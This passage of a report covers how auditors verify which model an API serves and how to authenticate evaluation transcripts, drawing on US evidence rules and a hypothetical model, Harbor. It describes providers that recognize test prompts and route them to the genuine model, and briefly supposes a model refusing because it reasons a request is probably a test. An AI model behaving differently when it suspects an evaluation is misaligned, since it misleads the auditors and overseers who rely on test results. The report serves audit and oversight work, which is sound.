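- the type of chip
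- the exact weights, at the precision the provider used
- how the provider divided the work among chips
- the versions of all the relevant software
- the number of requests that the chip processed together at each step

Only the last of these normally changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The verifier also needs the seed and the other sampling settings to reproduce the same tokens.

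The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). In one test on Qwen3-4B, a small model, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values in one block of the model for a text of 4,000 tokens. Because the rounding depends on the hardware and software, an exact match is also evidence that the provider described its equipment correctly.

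The program is slow, but the verifier can check a random sample. If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Cankaya estimates that this would take about three server CPUs a day for a large model, and that imitating the GPU would multiply that by at least ten.

Random sampling is much weaker against a provider that cheats only during an audit. If 100 false test records are hidden among 10 million ordinary ones, checking 3,200 at random has about a 3 percent chance of finding any. The verifier should instead replay every record from the audit and use random sampling only for the public service.

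Cankaya's program covers only NVIDIA chips and doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include many leading systems. These models generally gave repeatable results in the experiments, so a verifier with the same type of chip could still replay them. Providers could also use software whose rounding doesn't depend on how many requests they process together. An early version of that approach reduced speed by about 20 percent, but DeepSeek reports very little slowdown in its V4 models.

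### Cryptographic proofs

Attestation requires trust in a chip maker, and replay requires someone outside the company to have the weights. A zero-knowledge proof requires neither. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. For each answer, it produces a proof that the committed weights lead to that answer, and anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. The proving software turns every step of the calculation into equations that would almost certainly not hold if any step were wrong.

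Cryptographic proof gives the strongest guarantee of these methods, but it is very slow. For zkLLM, a leading system, Karvonen and colleagues cite 986 seconds to generate commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Repeating both for every token of a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days. That is probably a worst case, since a provider should be able to reuse a commitment to the same weights, but proving even one pass takes far longer than a customer would wait.

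*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives a weaker guarantee in return for speed. The provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to all the activations from a calculation, so it can't change them later. The verifier picks one number at random from the model's final output and asks for the activations and weights that produced it. After checking that calculation, the verifier picks one of those activations at random, checks how the model computed it, and repeats this step back to the original prompt.

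The verifier follows a whole path because scattered checks could miss a substituted model. Related models often behave almost identically in their early stages and diverge later. The measured difference between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B rose from about 0.01 in the first block of the model to 0.27 in the last. A random check near the start might therefore pass even if the provider had used the wrong model.

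The researchers ran both systems on Llama-2-7B using the same computer. The proof sizes for zkLLM come from its original paper.

| | zkLLM | Lightweight scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the provider | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, plus a fraction of a millisecond for each value opened |
| Time for the verifier | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kilobytes | About 3.4 megabytes |

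The lightweight scheme is designed to catch a provider that runs a substantially different model and submits that model's activations. Its formal guarantee doesn't cover a provider that invents activations to fit the approved weights. The researchers tried to forge such activations for Llama-2-7B and failed in about 3.5 million path checks, but they used prompts of at most ten tokens, and a cleverer method might succeed. The scheme might also miss a lightly quantized copy, because the verifier has to allow for some rounding error. Each check reveals some of the weights and activations, so a developer might allow it only for an inspector bound to secrecy.

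Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method for settling disputes between two servers, at least one of which is honest. If the servers give different answers, a referee repeatedly halves the disputed part of the calculation until it finds the first step where they differ. This takes about 40 rounds for a trillion-step calculation, and the referee then has to check only that step. Opposing sides in litigation similarly narrow a case to the point they disagree about. For a closed model, however, the developer would have to let an independent party run a second copy.

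### Choosing a method

| Method | What it shows | Whom the reader must trust | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A protected machine loaded these weights and produced this answer | The chip vendor, and whoever reviewed the software | Prompts, filters or routing outside the protected machine |
| Token replay | The tokens fit these weights, settings and seed, within rounding error | The verifier who holds the trusted copy | Small changes, especially on different hardware |
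| Activation match | The text is consistent with these weights | The verifier who holds the trusted copy | Whether the model wrote the text |
| Bit-exact replay | The recorded computation is correct to the last bit | The verifier, and whoever selects the records | Records the provider never disclosed |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights lead to this answer | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | Whether an auditor tested those weights |
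| Lightweight proof | The provider probably didn't run a very different model | The researchers' experiments on forgery | Skilled forgery, and perhaps small changes |

For Harbor's March test, token replay is probably the best choice. There are only 100 transcripts, so an inspector with access to the weights can check them all, using seeds the auditor chose. If the developer disputes a result, bit-exact replay can show whether rounding explains it.

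The public service is harder to check because it produces far more answers and has to respond quickly. GPU attestation would cover every answer if the hardware can run the model at an acceptable cost. Otherwise, an inspector could replay a random sample each day. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, daily checks would wrongly flag an honest provider three or four times a year, so a flag should lead to a larger sample before anyone accuses the provider of changing the model.

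Full cryptographic proofs are too slow for a public service, but they might suit a lawsuit over a single answer, where hours of computing would cost little compared with legal fees. The provider would need to have made a cryptographic commitment to its weights before the dispute.

All three methods require a closed model's developer to cooperate by installing the hardware, sharing the weights with an inspector or producing the proofs. If the developer refuses, the auditor has to work out which model is running from the model's answers alone.

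## Identifying a model from its outputs

Courts often have to decide who wrote a document when the main evidence is the document itself. The *Federal Rules of Evidence* offer two ways to authenticate such a document. Under Rule 901(b)(3), an expert or the jury compares the disputed item with "an authenticated specimen", such as a letter that the supposed writer admits writing. Under Rule 901(b)(4), the party offering the item points to its contents, internal patterns or other distinctive characteristics, "taken together with all the circumstances".

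An auditor can use both methods to check whether an API is serving the advertised model. The specimen is a set of answers from a trusted copy of the model. The distinctive characteristics are recurring patterns in the model's answers, such as the words it tends to use.

### Letters, phone calls and specimens

The drafters' note to Rule 901 gives examples of distinctive characteristics. A letter may mention facts that only one person knew, or it may reply to an earlier letter that the proponent has authenticated. Its language may also suggest that a particular person did or did not write it.

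The drafters were more cautious about people who identify themselves. A stranger phoning and giving a name isn't enough to authenticate a call, but it is enough if the witness dialed a person's listed number and whoever answered gave that person's name. Similarly, an auditor who sends a request to a developer's published address has good evidence that the developer's service replied. The address is much weaker evidence of which model wrote the reply.

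Asking a model what it is does little to identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four openly available models questions such as "Who are you?" The models could name their family and developer, but they gave details such as their size correctly less than 5 percent of the time. When a system prompt identified three of them as Meta's LLaMA, they generally answered that they were.

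A comparison also needs a genuine specimen. An English statute of 1854 allowed comparison only with handwriting "proved to the satisfaction of the judge to be genuine". The drafters of the federal rule rejected that standard, so a specimen now needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find it genuine. The older standard is safer for audits, because if the trusted copy of the model is actually another version, every comparison with it will be misleading.

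The drafters treated all kinds of comparison alike, and cited a case in which jurors compared ballistics evidence. But in a comment published by the Minnesota Legislature, a committee approves of jurors comparing handwriting and warns against assuming that they can compare bullets or fingerprints without an expert. Model outputs are more like fingerprints than handwriting, because two versions of a model may write equally good answers and differ only in how often they use certain words, a difference nobody can see in a handful of transcripts.

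### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption to abandon only if the evidence against it is strong. Here the null hypothesis is that the API serves the specified model faithfully, giving every possible answer *y* to each test prompt *x* with the same probability as the specified model:

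P(*y* | *x*) for the served model = P(*y* | *x*) for the specified model

A false positive occurs when the test flags an API for which the null hypothesis is true. The auditor sets the acceptable rate of false positives in advance, often at 5 percent. Power is the probability that the test flags an API for which the null hypothesis is false. A test's power varies, because an entirely different model is easier to detect than a slightly altered copy of the right one.

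The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the trusted copy and the API, then measures how far apart the two sets are. Gao and colleagues use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = mean *k*(*a*, *a*′) + mean *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* and *a*′ are two answers from the trusted copy, *b* and *b*′ are two from the API, and *k* is the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. The most effective measure of similarity was the number of positions at which both answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the API match at 14, and one from each source match at 9. The MMD is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

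A permutation test can show whether an MMD of 8 is too large to be due to chance. Software pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates the MMD. It does this perhaps 1,000 times. If the API is faithful, it makes no difference which group an answer is in, so an MMD of 8 should not be unusual among the shuffled results. If only 12 of the 1,000 shuffles produce an MMD of at least 8, the p-value is 1.2 percent, and a test with a 5 percent limit on false positives flags the API.

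With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against copies that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of words). In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves one model) for Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, and each test cost less than a dollar.

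Some endpoints' outputs differed from those of the genuine weights as much as an entirely different model's would. The hosts may have swapped the model, but unusual settings can also change the outputs. Together AI passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

### Quantized copies

Cai and colleagues tried several methods of detecting the substitution that probably tempts providers most, a quantized copy of the right model. They first trained classifiers, programs that read an answer and predict which version wrote it. For four models and their 8-bit copies, the classifiers were right between 48.7 and 51.7 percent of the time, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Similar classifiers had earlier told different models apart about 98 percent of the time. A single answer can therefore be good evidence of which model wrote it but almost no evidence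 of the model's precision.

Model equality testing combines many answers, so it should detect smaller differences. But in Cai and colleagues' experiments, its power against 8-bit copies of the smaller models stayed below 20 percent, far below the median power Gao and colleagues had reported. It did better on two Llama models with 70 billion weights, as long as every answer came from the quantized copy. When only one answer in five came from that copy, power fell to about 5 percent, which was also the false-positive rate, so the test was about as likely to flag an honest provider as a dishonest one.

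Log probabilities gave a stronger signal. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigned to its tokens, and some APIs return them with the answer. An auditor who has the weights can compute them independently and compare the results. Even quantization changes them, but so do differences in chips and software. A provider can also stop returning them. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed, including Anthropic, returned none.

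### When only some answers come from another model

A provider could save money with less risk of being noticed by replacing only some answers. Suppose Harbor's developer sends 2 percent of requests to a cheaper model, and an auditor can recognize every substituted answer. If the auditor sends 100 requests, the probability that they all reach the genuine model is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so the auditor has about an 87 percent chance of catching at least one substitution.

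An auditor can't realistically expect to identify the source of every answer correctly. If the auditor's method mistakes 1 percent of genuine answers for substituted ones, testing 100 answers from an honest provider will produce at least one false alarm 63 percent of the time. The auditor therefore has to flag the API only if it produces more suspicious answers than an honest provider would.

Honest providers that host the same weights also choose different levels of randomness, penalties for repeating words and default system prompts, often without documenting them. A test that compares each provider with one fixed configuration may therefore flag honest ones. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a four-step test.

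1. The auditor runs each answer through a trusted copy of the claimed model and calculates how improbable its tokens are, compared with those of a typical answer from that model.
2. The auditor adjusts the temperature in this calculation until the batch as a whole looks typical. This cancels out differences that affect every answer, such as a host's preference for more randomness.
3. The auditor counts the answers that are still improbable, meaning more than three standard deviations from typical.
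4. The auditor flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from running the same steps on the trusted copy's own answers under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

On 26 real endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. When they replaced 10 percent of the answers with answers from other models, the median power with 200 requests was 99 percent across 16 combinations of models and settings. Model equality testing, adapted to allow for the same honest differences, had no power in their comparisons at that substitution rate.

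The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the claimed model. In one set-up with long answers, the power to detect it never rose above 7 percent, even when a quarter of 400 answers came from the older release. Very low rates of substitution are also hard to detect. The thresholds ranged from five to eight suspicious answers in 200, but at a substitution rate of 2 percent, 200 requests would contain only about four substituted answers. The 87 percent in the Harbor example is therefore much better than an auditor should expect in practice.

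The allowances for honest differences suit a customer checking whether she is getting the model she paid for, but they are less suitable for a safety audit. The plausible configurations include a default system prompt and weights quantized to 4 bits, which are the kinds of change Harbor's developer made on April 1. The test usually flagged one host that adds its own system prompt, but it nearly always passed hosts using 4-bit weights when the answers were short. Harbor's auditor would need to reset the threshold to allow only the configurations that the certificate of identity permits.

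### A secret mark in the model's summaries

Some services display a short summary of the model's reasoning next to its answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses these summaries to give each model a distinctive characteristic on purpose. Before release, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30 percent of the vocabulary for each model, then trains a small add-on that makes the model favor those words in its summaries. To check a model's identity later, the auditor counts the chosen words in a summary and compares the total with what the model the service claims to run normally produces.

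The main tests used four small models, with the false-positive rate set at 1 percent. On average, the method detected 99.9 percent of substitutions in summaries about mathematics, 100 percent in those about programming, and 97.5 percent in those about general questions. In the worst case, when a model with 1.5 billion weights replaced one with 7 billion, the method detected 87.4 percent of substitutions.

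The mark was less dependable in other conditions. For the smallest model, the method detected only 4 to 45 percent of 8-bit copies, depending on the subject. Rewriting the summaries using a second language reduced average detection to 79 percent. A provider could also train a cheaper model to imitate marked summaries, and in the worst case the test accepted 63 percent of the imitations.

The mark also authenticates only the summary, so a provider could have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. The method requires the provider's cooperation too, and a provider willing to install the add-on might instead agree to let an inspector replay its answers, which would test the answers themselves.

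### What a flag or a pass is worth

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) uses likelihood ratios to connect the error rates of detectors to legal standards. The paper covers synthetic images, audio and video, but the same arithmetic applies to models. If a test flags 99 percent of dishonest providers and 1 percent of honest ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 99 ÷ 1 = 99.

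The ratio shows how far to revise an earlier opinion:

odds after the test = likelihood ratio × odds before the test

Suppose an auditor believes that 1 percent of providers substitute models, and uses a test that flags 99 percent of those providers and 1 percent of honest ones. Out of 10,000 providers, the test would flag 99 of the 100 dishonest ones and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so half of its flags would be wrong. In terms of odds, a flag multiplies the auditor's initial odds of 1 to 99 by 99, which makes them even.

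A starting estimate that 1 percent of providers substitute models is probably far too low for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 while bypassing the developers' regional restrictions. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's API and 37 percent through the resellers. If half the providers in a market substitute models, a flag from the same test is right 99 percent of the time.

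A party that wants to authenticate a model would offer a passed test as evidence, so the relevant figure is the likelihood ratio of a pass. This is the probability that an honest provider passes, divided by the probability that a dishonest one does. The table gives both ratios, calculated from published error rates. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured their error rates on six endpoints whose models they knew. Their fingerprinting tool sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers.

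| Test and conditions | False positives | Power | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined test | 1% | 99% | 99 | 99 |
| Fingerprinting (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) | 3% | 95% | 32 | 19 |
| Model equality testing (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) | 4.7% | 81.3% | 17 | 5 |
| Model equality testing, one answer in five from an 8-bit copy (Cai and colleagues) | 5% | About 5% | 1 | 1 |
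| API-TAIL, one short answer in ten from the previous release (Mei and colleagues) | At most 3.5% | 33% | At least 9 | Less than 1.5 |
| Marked summaries, hardest substitute (Zhang, Sun and colleagues) | 1% | 87.4% | 87 | 8 |

A flag can be much stronger evidence than a pass from the same test. In the API-TAIL example, a flag is fairly good evidence of substitution, but a pass hardly changes the odds because two-thirds of the dishonest providers would also pass. An auditor who reports that a model passed should state the test's power against the most plausible substitutes, because readers can infer little about the strength of a pass from the false-positive rate alone.

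### A provider that recognizes the test

All of these error rates depend on the provider treating test requests like any others. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could treat them differently, by comparing incoming requests with published benchmark questions, sending any that match to the genuine model, and answering the rest with a cheaper one.

Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars. Its software recognized the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. Laboratories could measure emissions accurately and still approve a car that polluted far more on the road. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions during normal driving.

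Sending more queries doesn't help if the provider recognizes all of them, because every answer will be genuine. If Harbor's developer recognized half the queries, the substitution rate in the test would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the chance of catching at least one substitution in 100 requests would drop from 87 to 63 percent.

Providers can recognize some tests more easily than others. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of options such as numbers, letters or colors. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them. The full test repeats five such questions 50 times each, which a provider could easily notice. API-TAIL uses a different prompt for each request, and its prompts include real conversations, so it should be harder to recognize.

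Auditors can improve their chances of testing the model that customers use by sending requests from ordinary customer accounts over several days. They could also ask customers to donate past conversations, since the provider would have responded before anyone chose them for a test.

Hardware attestation avoids the problem if it covers every customer's answers. Its overhead may also be smaller than the fivefold increase that Schnabl and colleagues estimated. Cai and colleagues found that protected hardware reduced throughput by less than 3 percent when they ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on a single NVIDIA H100 chip handling 64 requests at once.

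### Finding a specimen for a closed model

A good output test could probably meet the low standard for authentication. Courts let jurors compare handwriting by eye, and a statistical comparison with measured error rates can be stronger evidence. Under Rule 901(b)(4), the proponent could add evidence of the surrounding circumstances, such as the provider's published address, the snapshot name in each response and the provider's change log.

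Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose a minimum likelihood ratio of 10 under Rule 901. The rule contains no such number, and a fixed minimum fits it poorly because the judge considers an item together with all the other evidence. But the proposal is a useful check on weak tests. In the table, only the fingerprinting tool and the imagined test have a ratio above 10 for a pass. A pass with a ratio close to 1 shouldn't count as authentication, since a substituted model would be almost as likely to pass as the real one.

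A court would still need an authenticated specimen for comparison. If a model's weights are open, an auditor can download them and run a trusted copy. For closed models, Miao and colleagues use answers from the developer's own API as the specimen and compare resellers' answers with them. In a detailed test of four models, more than 99.5 percent of decisions were correct with 250 requests, and each audit cost less than five cents.

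Comparison with a specimen works for a reseller because the specimen comes from a different company. When an auditor is checking the developer, the developer's API is in dispute, so it can't also be the specimen. Log-probability comparison and API-TAIL don't solve this, because both require the auditor to have the weights.

Gao and colleagues point out that the reference answers can come from the same API at an earlier date, so the auditor can still make a partial specimen. During the March test, Harbor's auditor could collect a few thousand answers to simple questions, then ask the same questions from an ordinary account after the release and again in May. If the answers had shifted, the auditor could suspend the finding and ask the developer what had changed.

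Miao and colleagues found that their test can flag an endpoint when its settings have changed, even if the model is the same. This is a drawback when checking a reseller, but it helps here because Harbor's refusal rate depends on the settings as well as the weights. The auditor could detect a change caused by a new system prompt, but couldn't tell whether the prompt or the weights had changed.

If the answers hadn't shifted, the auditor would have evidence that Harbor still behaved like the tested system on those questions, but rare or unrelated behavior might have changed. The match also wouldn't show that the March answers came from harbor-0301, because the developer controlled which model produced them. To establish that, an outside inspector would have to replay them on a trusted copy of the weights.

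## Authenticating transcripts of model behavior

An inspector who replays Harbor's March answers can check only the transcripts she receives, and genuine transcripts can still mislead. For example, the auditor's report might accurately quote an exchange in which Harbor wrote working attack software. Readers would see the exchange differently if they knew that the auditor had sent the same request 5,000 times and received such an answer once, or that the log had left out a system prompt telling Harbor it was helping a security team test its own network.

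Readers of a transcript need to know whether anyone altered it, whether it is complete, which system produced it, and whether someone picked it from many others. The Federal Rules of Evidence offer useful guidance on each question.

### Was it altered? Originals and duplicates

Rule 1002 requires a party that wants to prove a document's contents to produce the original, unless another rule or a statute allows a substitute. Under Rule 1001, any printout or display of a computer file counts as an original if it accurately reflects the stored information. Rule 1003 allows a duplicate, meaning a copy made by a process that accurately reproduces the original, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the copy would be unfair.

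The natural original of an evaluation transcript is the file that the test software wrote as each reply arrived. Answers that someone retyped for the report are neither originals nor duplicates, because retyping can introduce errors. Screenshots are risky because anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before capturing it. The auditor should keep the raw file and record its hash on the day of the test.

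In *State v. Amyda* (2026), a defendant suggested that a video of him committing sexual abuse might be a deepfake, but offered no evidence (case cited in Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). An Iowa appeal court used the wording of the duplicates rule and held that "bare conjecture" did not raise a genuine question. By that standard, a developer couldn't cast doubt on a transcript just by pointing out that transcripts are easy to fake, but it could by producing its own record of the same request with a different reply.

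### Is it complete? Rule 106

Under Rule 106, if one party introduces all or part of a statement, the other side can require that party to introduce, at the same time, any other part or any other statement that in fairness should be considered with it.

Harbor's developer could use this principle to insist that the report print the system prompt and earlier messages in the conversation beside the quoted exchange. Without the prompt, a reader can't tell whether Harbor helps strangers attack networks or helps only people it has been told are security staff. Fairness doesn't require the report to print everything, so a long document that had no bearing on the answer can stay in an appendix.

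Hidden reasoning is harder to record. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but providers often show customers only a summary of it or nothing at all, so an auditor who works through the API often can't log the full text. That text can change what an answer means. If Harbor refused a request after reasoning that the request was probably a test, the refusal would be weak evidence of how Harbor treats real attackers.

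The developer might release the reasoning behind one bad answer because that reasoning makes the answer look innocent. In fairness, the developer should then let the auditor see the reasoning for the whole test. If it releases no reasoning, the log should list the reasoning as "not disclosed".

### Which system produced it? Business records

Courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as evidence that its content is true, but Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. The record must have been made promptly, by someone with knowledge or from information they provided, as a regular practice of the business. A Rule 902(11) certificate covers these same conditions. The exception doesn't apply if the opponent shows that the source of the information or the way the record was prepared makes the record untrustworthy.

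Harbor's replies probably don't need the exception. Furman writes that the hearsay rule likely doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But logs often also contain statements by people, such as an engineer's note that a run used harbor-0301.

That note would meet the rule's conditions if the engineer who set up the run on March 1 wrote it the same day, in a log the company keeps for every run. A spreadsheet that the developer compiled in May, after a customer complained, would be less likely to meet them, because the developer made it late, for a special purpose, and with a reason to prefer one answer. An auditor can apply the same conditions to any log that names the system under test, even when no court is involved.

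### Was it picked from many? Summaries of large records

Rule 1006 lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of records too voluminous for a court to examine conveniently, provided that the party makes the records available to the other parties.

"Harbor refused 97 of 100 requests" is a summary of this kind, but a single quoted exchange isn't, because it doesn't show what the other runs contained. One exchange in which Harbor writes attack software can still disprove a claim that it never does. To support any claim about how often Harbor writes attack software, the auditor has to report the number of runs and explain how they chose the example.

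Selective publication can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose Harbor refuses 93 percent of the time. It would refuse at least 97 requests in about 7 percent of batches of 100. A developer that ran ten batches and published only the best would have a 54 percent chance of reporting at least 97 refusals, without altering any transcripts.

The most useful part of Rule 1006 for audits is its requirement that other parties have access to the underlying records. If some transcripts are too dangerous to publish, the auditor can deposit the full set with a third party that the developer also trusts. For tests through the API, the developer can check that set against its own count of the auditor's requests.

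### A log in which changes show

Access to the full set of records is useful only if the set has not changed since the day of the test. A hash chain is one way to show this. Software computes each record's hash from its contents and the previous record's hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier records. Whoever keeps the log then signs the latest hash, has an outside service timestamp it, and publishes it.

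Suppose Harbor's log has three records, each giving the number of refusals in a batch of ten requests: 9, 4 and 10. A real log would use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy rule is easier to follow:

new hash = last two digits of (3 × previous hash + refusals)

The chain starts from an agreed number, here 50. The first hash is 59, the last two digits of 3 × 50 + 9 = 159. The second is 81, from 3 × 59 + 4 = 181, and the third is 53, from 3 × 81 + 10 = 253. The developer publishes 53 on March 1. In April, one of its employees changes the embarrassing 4 to a 9.

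| Record | Refusals in the original | Original hash | Refusals after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 59 | 9 | 59 |
| 2 | 4 | 81 | 9 | 86 |
| 3 | 10 | 53 | 10 | 68 |

If the employee leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recomputes the chain will get 86 where the log has 81, which identifies the second record as the problem. If the employee replaces the stored hashes too, the log will be consistent, and the change can be detected only by comparing the final hash with the published one, 53. Publishing the final hash also makes it possible to detect that someone has cut off the end of the log. Without the third record, the chain ends at 81 and looks sound to anyone who doesn't know that it should end at 53.

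The developer can rewrite the log freely until it publishes a hash, so it should publish one as soon as the test ends. With two-digit hashes, a forger could also search for other edits that produce the hash 53, but such a search isn't practical with SHA-256.

### Missing records and false ones

A hash chain can't reveal that a record was never written. If the developer ran four batches and logged only three, the chain of three would pass every check. The chain also can't show that a record is true. If the software writes "9" when Harbor refused four times, the false record will still have a valid hash.

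A second log, kept by the auditor, helps with both problems. The auditor can number the requests in advance, keep a separate hash chain, and exchange latest hashes with the developer at the end of each day. If the auditor sent 100 requests and the developer's log has 98, the auditor or the developer has to explain the difference. A second log doesn't work for tests the developer runs privately on its own model, because nobody else knows how many there were. The developer could announce each test before running it, but outsiders would still have to trust that it hadn't run others.

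### AuditWeave, NovaFabric and AIREP

Three papers from 2026 describe logs built on these ideas, each written by the log's designer. The simplest log is a small Python library. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports that the library took 22.42 microseconds to record an event, compared with 0.24 for an unprotected list, but this is still a small fraction of the time a model takes to answer. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Nakrani also edited, reordered, deleted and inserted records in 2,000 trials, and the software detected every change.

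The perfect score mainly confirms that the code works as designed, as Nakrani acknowledges. AuditWeave would catch the employee who changed only the 4, but it doesn't yet publish its latest hash anywhere outside the log, so someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain without being detected.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system for recording AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The system creates a sealed file for each run, with a signature, an outside timestamp and an entry in an append-only log. In tests, it rejected all three kinds of tampering and recorded every expected call to a model or tool. But across ten scenarios it captured only about 65 percent of the expected evidence, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of events.

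The 65 percent figure matters more to an auditor than the tampering result, because a log can be fully protected against tampering and still be missing a third of the evidence. NovaFabric is also not designed to capture the model's internal reasoning. Anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. The design would let an outsider verify a run with standard tools, but no outsider has tried this yet.

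*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) comes closest to the full procedure in the Harbor example. At its highest assurance level, an independent witness signs the latest hash together with the chain's length and the time. The protocol also requires each record to state what it does and doesn't cover. An experimental add-on for evaluation results prevents a test that nobody ran from appearing as a pass. AIREP uses separate records for a decision, the instruction that followed, the action and its effect, because "the system blocked it" could refer to any of them.

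So far, the evidence for AIREP concerns whether the software follows its own specification. All 54 project release checks passed. A verifier written by an outsider agreed with the expected results in 17 of 18 cases, and the project attributes the one mismatch to an error in the expected result. The outsider had those results in advance, so this wasn't a blind test. Abak didn't measure speed or performance at scale. Abak warns that a valid signature doesn't make a report true, that omitted events go undetected, and that a dishonest witness could sign two conflicting versions of a log.

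An audit could adopt the basic method now, since hash chains take little computation and are well understood. None of the three papers shows that a log kept by a developer is accurate or complete.

### Sending the prompt again

Getting a different answer when resending a transcript's prompt is weak evidence that the transcript is inaccurate. Randomness and rounding can change the answer, and the provider may have changed the model snapshot or the system prompt since the test. An agent's answer may differ for other reasons, such as a changed web page or a tool that now returns something else.

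Suppose a transcript shows Harbor helping with a break-in, and Harbor does help with 3 percent of such requests. If the developer reruns the prompt 20 times, there is a 54 percent chance that Harbor will refuse every time, even though the transcript is genuine. The developer would need 99 reruns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

A matching answer doesn't prove that a transcript is authentic either. If Harbor refuses with the same stock sentence every time, a forger can type that sentence into a fake transcript, and every rerun will match it.

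Reruns are better for checking rates than for checking a particular exchange. If the auditor reports that Harbor helped in 40 of 100 runs, and a second team gets 2 of 100 from the same snapshot with the same settings, something is wrong with one of the tests or its log. To check a particular exchange, an inspector needs an exact replay on trusted weights, which is possible only if the log includes the seed, the settings and the full text the model received.

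"Replay" can also mean feeding the recorded replies back to the agent's program instead of calling the model, as the software does in one of NovaFabric's modes. In tests, no scenario made a live call to a model, though only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion. This kind of replay can help an investigator see what the agent's program did with the replies, but it can't show that the model gave them, because they come from the record in dispute.

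### Draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes

When one side claims that an exhibit is an AI fake, the court has to decide how much each side must prove. Draft Rule 901(c), which the advisory committee has been refining, divides that decision into two steps.

1. The challenger must present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" by generative AI. Simply calling the item a fake is not enough.
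2. The proponent must then persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

An exhibit that the judge thinks is probably fake can still reach the jury under the present low standard for authentication, but the judge would exclude it under the second step. Testimony from someone who recognizes the item ordinarily wouldn't be enough to authenticate it, since a good fake can fool a person who knows the real thing. The challenger would also have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court ordered otherwise.

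The draft isn't in force. According to Furman, the committee decided in May 2026 that an amendment was not warranted "at least for now", but wanted a text ready in case one became necessary. The committee opened its October 15 meeting with a panel on deepfakes. Five days later, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the text was still an unapproved working draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

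Capra, the committee's reporter, argued for the rule in an April memo. One of its examples was *Matter of M.S.* (2026), in which New York's highest court voted 4–3 that a party had not properly authenticated videos that appeared to show child abuse. Details in the videos matched the real room, but the majority thought deepfakes had made such matches weaker evidence that a video is authentic. A dissenting judge objected that anyone could now demand expert proof by claiming that a video was a deepfake, and preferred the federal draft. Capra argues that the rule's first step would stop unsupported deepfake claims, while the second would give the court a suitable standard when a claim has some basis. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), for example, a federal court accepted a disputed recording because a witness knew the speaker's voice, even though a cloned voice would imitate the one the witness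 knew.

Academic work also supports the worry behind the draft. An abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) points out that the current rules assume people can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for authentication to work.

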